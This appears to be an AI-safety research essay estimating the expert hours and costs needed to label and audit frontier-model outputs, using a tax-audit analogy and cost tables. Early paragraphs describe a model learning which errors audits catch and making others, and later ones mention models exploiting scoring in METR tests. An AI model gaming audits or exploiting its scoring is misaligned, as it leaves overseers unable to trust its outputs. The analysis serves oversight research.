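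Threatening taxpayers with an audit doesn't always make them report more income. In a Minnesota experiment that Joel Slemrod and colleagues reported in 2001, letters promising a close examination led people with low and middle incomes to report more, but those with high incomes reported less on average. Henderson and colleagues note that an audit that finds nothing wrong may also seem unfair and can reduce later compliance.

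AI training favors accepted errors when audits are too rare to make those errors lower the average reward, much as a taxpayer who cares only about average income would evade tax when audits are rare. Heavier penalties help less than they would with taxpayers, because GRPO largely cancels them. Lower audit rates can still work with a different training method. The correction from Moya and colleagues reduced accepted errors at all three audit probabilities they tested, in each of five runs.

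The comparison fails because a training algorithm does not anticipate audits as taxpayers do. The Danish letters changed what people declared before any audit took place. A training algorithm updates the model using only the rewards given, so a penalty that the developer announces but never applies has no effect. The model first has to produce an error, and an audit has to catch it. Training may then also reduce similar errors that nobody audited, but it does this by changing the model's parameters rather than through deterrence.

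A model that has information about audits and can use it to predict what they will check could behave more like a taxpayer. It might avoid errors it predicts an audit will catch and still make others, as the Danish taxpayers did with income that nobody else reported. A developer would then learn little from auditing only the kinds of output that the model predicts will be checked.

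## How much expert time frontier models would need

To budget for any of these methods, a developer has to convert labels into hours. Let N be the number of outputs that need an expert label, m the number of labels per output and t the hours per label. A second specialist rechecks a share q of the labels. Specialists also disagree about a share d of the outputs, and each of these takes s hours to settle. The total is

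$$H = N m t\,(1 + q) + N d s$$

For example, a developer might want two labels on each of 10,000 research plans, with each label taking half an hour. Specialists would recheck 5% of the labels, and two of them would spend half an hour discussing each of the 20% of plans on which they disagreed. The labels would take 10,000 hours, the rechecks 500 and the discussions 2,000. At $150 an hour, those 12,500 hours would cost about $1.9 million.

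The next table gives a low and a high assumption for each part.

| Part of the estimate | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that need a label | 2,000 | 100,000 | 50 |
| Labels per output | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Hours per label | 0.25 | 2.7 | 11 |
| Rechecks and disagreements | Add 5% | Add 50% | 1.4 |
| Total hours | 525 | 1.2 million | 2,300 |

The number of outputs matters most. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for half of the difference between the two totals, and the hours per label account for just under a third. Rechecking labels and resolving disagreements hardly affect the total, so a developer that skips these steps saves little expert time and loses its main protection against careless labels.

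### Three illustrative budgets

The savings in Ye and Benton's experiments show how the number of outputs can affect a budget. The table assumes half an hour per label, $150 an hour, one label per output and no rechecks.

| Case | Expert labels | Hours | Cost | Specialists needed to finish in two weeks | Possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 100,000 | 50,000 | $7.5 million | 625 | 100% by definition |
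| Tenfold saving | 10,000 | 5,000 | $750,000 | 63 | 100% for research plans |
| Fiftyfold saving | 2,000 | 1,000 | $150,000 | 13 | At most 35% for short stories |

The fiftyfold saving came with much lower performance. For stories, fine-tuning the proxy on smaller batches achieved about 80% of the improvement and would cost as little as $375,000 at these rates. Spending $225,000 less would give up more than half of the possible improvement.

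These budgets are only illustrative because the expert in those experiments was a language model. The method also needs written critiques, and if each critique takes an hour, the expert time doubles for every entry in the table.

Experts also have to provide the labels in rounds. If batches are the size of those in Ye and Benton's smallest fine-tuning runs and each critique takes half an hour, a team of 20 specialists would need almost two weeks for the first 3,000 critiques and about a week for the 1,500 at each update.

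A frontier model has to do well in many fields. If 50 fields each needed 10,000 labels, the total would be 250,000 hours and $37.5 million. Some of what a model learns in one field should carry over to others, so the real total is probably lower, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Label counts from earlier models

Leading developers now rarely publish how many labels they use, though developers once did. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the reward model on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. In 2023, Meta reported collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2.

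These counts are a poor guide to expert hours, because comparing two chatbot answers can take a couple of minutes. At two minutes each, Meta's comparisons would have taken about 47,000 hours, close to the 50,000 hours needed for 100,000 half-hour labels. At half an hour each, they would have taken 700,000 hours.

Current work for specialists can take even longer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature about people who train AI systems, describes a project run by the data company Mercor. Several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for a good answer. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

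### What developers pay

Advertised pay varies widely, even within a field. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily survey by the job board AITraining.jobs, compares the median hourly rates that different platforms advertise. The figures below are for December 4, 2026, and the last column multiplies them by the 5,000 hours in the tenfold case.

| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Cost of 5,000 hours |
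|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | $185,000–$900,000 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | $100,000–$705,000 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | $90,000–$900,000 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | $150,000–$550,000 |

Part of the gap probably comes from where the platforms hire. For math and science roles open to US residents, the median across all platforms was $90 an hour, so $150 is a high rate for ordinary specialist work. Rare expertise costs more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, mentions offers of $170 an hour for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $400 for civil rights attorneys. A developer that hires through a vendor pays the vendor's margin on top of these wages.

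Demand has been shifting toward experts. Fortune (2024) reported that labeling costs were rising partly because companies were hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists. PYMNTS reported that by October 2026 experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

The best-known figure for total spending is about $1 billion a year for each major laboratory. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a guide from a recruiting company, attributes this figure to a Time magazine investigation. At $150 an hour, $1 billion would buy 6.7 million hours, or a year of full-time work from more than 3,300 people. But the money also pays for annotators who earn as little as $15 an hour, and for demonstrations and other data besides expert judgments.

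A leaked OpenAI forecast suggests a lower number. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives $500 million for acquiring training data in one year, which presumably includes data that nobody labeled. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI counts some human work under another heading or spent much less than other laboratories.

OpenAI spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). The $7.5 million case is 0.04% of that, and the 50-field budget is 0.2%. The largest developers can afford large numbers of half-hour labels. A university group with a $100,000 grant could buy about 1,300 of them.

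### How longer tasks change the result

Half an hour is enough to read a research plan, but models now attempt much longer work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model with a 50% *time horizon* of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

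Let L be the time a person would need to do the task and r the share of that time that a review takes. The hours per label are then rL, so one label on each of N outputs takes

$$H = N r L$$

If reviewing a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, a 27-hour task takes 2.7 hours to review. Ten thousand labels then take 27,000 hours and cost $4.05 million, more than five times as much as the same number of labels that take half an hour each. The total rises to 270,000 hours if checking the work takes as long as doing it, and falls to 2,700 hours if a specialist can judge the result from a short demonstration in 1% of the time.

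Tasks are also getting longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. If that continued and reviews still took a tenth of the task's time, a year from now 10,000 labels would take 270,000 hours. A developer would have to cut the number of labels tenfold every year to keep its expert hours constant.

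This calculation is rough, partly because the human completion times for METR's new tasks are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large could move the 27,000-hour figure to as low as about 12,000 or as high as about 62,000. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

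A bigger problem is that the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, which software can mostly grade. Models handle much less of the work that needs an expert's judgment. Faisal cites estimates by the investor Ramez Naam, based on the companies' internal data, that models complete 80% of real-world tasks lasting about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These estimates aren't directly comparable with METR's, which use a lower 50% success rate, but they suggest that 27 hours is too long for a typical output that needs an expert today.

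The expert time needed depends on how fast agents work as well as how long their tasks are. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent three times as fast would finish a 27-hour task in nine hours. Working around the clock, it would produce enough for 7.2 hours of review a day, which is nearly a full-time job for one specialist. A developer running 1,000 such agents would need about 1,000 specialists on duty every day to read everything, so it has to choose what to review. METR chooses among its own test runs by having software and staff flag those in which a model may have exploited the scoring. Several people then review the flagged runs.

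### Whether better models will need fewer labels

Jacob Hilton raised this issue in a 2022 essay, *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* A developer can collect a few labels with great care or many with less, and Hilton asks how likely each combination of quantity and care is to produce an *aligned* model, meaning one that tries to do what people want.

A developer that needs only a few labels can scrutinize each one and perhaps even involve the public in choosing them. If it needs many, it has to delegate the work, train and check the labelers, and guard against people who deliberately introduce errors. A commenter gave the example of Google, which employed thousands of raters to judge search results and trained them with a 200-page handbook. Hilton worries that careless mistakes in such a system could cause a catastrophe even if the training method was perfect in theory.

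He gives several reasons to expect that developers will need fewer labels. Larger models learn more from each example, high quality may matter only in the last few rounds of training, and models could do most of the evaluation themselves. In the extreme case, a model already understands how people would evaluate its behavior and needs only a few labels to recognize that evaluation as its objective.

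However, reinforcement learning gets very little information from each reward. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so the 2,000 labels in the fiftyfold case carry at most as much information as 250 characters of plain text. Written critiques carry far more, which may help explain why they worked better than scores in Ye and Benton's story experiment. Hilton also expects smarter models to take on more specialized tasks, and people to have more to teach them about each one.

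Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, suggest that size alone can't remove the need for data. For models trained from scratch, the usual form for the error of a model of size M trained on D examples is

$$\text{error} = E + \frac{A}{M^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

where the other letters are constants. Because size and data have separate terms, a larger model can't make up for a lack of data beyond a certain point. Suppose a developer wants an error within 0.10 of the minimum E, and the model's size and its limited data each contribute 0.05. An infinitely large model would remove the first contribution, so the data could contribute the full 0.10. If b is 0.5, that cuts the number of examples needed to a quarter, and no increase in size can cut it further. Hilton notes that the formula doesn't apply to models that have already learned from large amounts of text, though he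 thinks some lower limit must exist for them too.

Results from such models, including Mallen and Belrose's, support using fewer labels when a task draws on knowledge the model already has. They don't show how many labels it takes to teach a standard of judgment that the model lacks.

#### A few hundred hours or a million

One commenter hoped that less than a few hundred hours of human feedback would be enough, because developers would readily accept such a small extra cost. They expected much of the training to rely on unlabeled data, but said this was only an intuition. Hilton also suspected that developers won't ultimately need much alignment data, but noted that training on human feedback already took thousands of hours. He thought developers would probably be willing to spend more than 1% of their total training costs on alignment, "essentially because people don't want to die."

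That 1% is now a large sum. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* reports that OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and possibly $19 billion in 2026.

| Position | Hours | Cost at $150 an hour | Half-hour labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter's hope, taken as 300 hours | 300 | $45,000 | 600 |
| Human feedback in 2022, taken as 5,000 hours | 5,000 | $750,000 | 10,000 |
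| 1% of OpenAI's expected 2025 training costs | 600,000 | $90 million | 1.2 million |
| 1% of its possible 2026 training costs | 1.27 million | $190 million | 2.5 million |

Hilton and the commenter disagree more about how many labels a developer can afford than about how many a model needs, and Hilton has the better case on affordability. A few hundred hours of expert time would be enough for some purposes. For example, a developer can use 600 random labels to estimate a model's approval rate with a standard error of about two percentage points. But Ye and Benton's smallest fine-tuning runs needed five times that number of critiques to begin, so the commenter's hope depends on better training methods than those tested so far.

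Another objection in the comments is that many different models can fit the same labels equally well, and some of them will behave badly in situations the labels don't cover. More labels rule out more of these models, but no amount of expert time can guarantee that the developer's model is safe.

### What money can't buy

Specialist labor as a whole isn't scarce. According to 凤凰网, Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If they average ten hours each, they supply 300,000 hours a week, so the platform could supply 50,000 hours in just over a day.

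Expert time is much scarcer in a narrow field. Suppose 200 people in the world can judge a certain kind of physics proof, and one in ten agrees to spend five hours a week on it. Together they supply 100 hours a week, so a 5,000-hour project takes almost a year. Higher pay would attract more of them, but even with all 200 working five hours a week, the project would take five weeks. Developers have the most reason to use methods that need less expert time in fields like this, because they can't buy the extra hours.

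Slow feedback is another limit. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is slow to confirm, such as when choosing a research direction. If training needs ten successive rounds of labels and each round depends on a six-week experiment, the experiments alone will take 60 weeks, whatever the budget.

Tired specialists also give worse labels. One worker in the 凤凰网 feature had her first project canceled by the client within days. When another offer came on a Sunday evening, she accepted it and worked until she had to sleep. The feature doesn't measure how fatigue affected her judgments. When comparing two models, the value of a yes-or-no label is roughly proportional to (2q − 1)², where q is now the chance that the label is correct. If fatigue lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%, the developer needs about 1.8 times as many labels for the same precision, so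 ten hours of tired work provide less information than six hours of rested work.

The hardest limit on expert oversight arises when the model is as good as the people who judge it. Models haven't reached that point in much professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. But the gap is closing. Faisal reports that on METR's task of designing new evaluations, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar," while every model a year earlier was "clearly below" it.

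As models improve, fewer people can correct them. If a field has 2,000 specialists and a model judges the field's problems better than 90% of them, only 200 can still be expected to improve on its judgments, and they are probably the busiest and most expensive. The others can contribute by working in panels, spending longer on each output or running experiments to see whether a plan works. These methods raise the number of labels per output or the hours per label, so expert time per output rises just as the model starts to produce more outputs.
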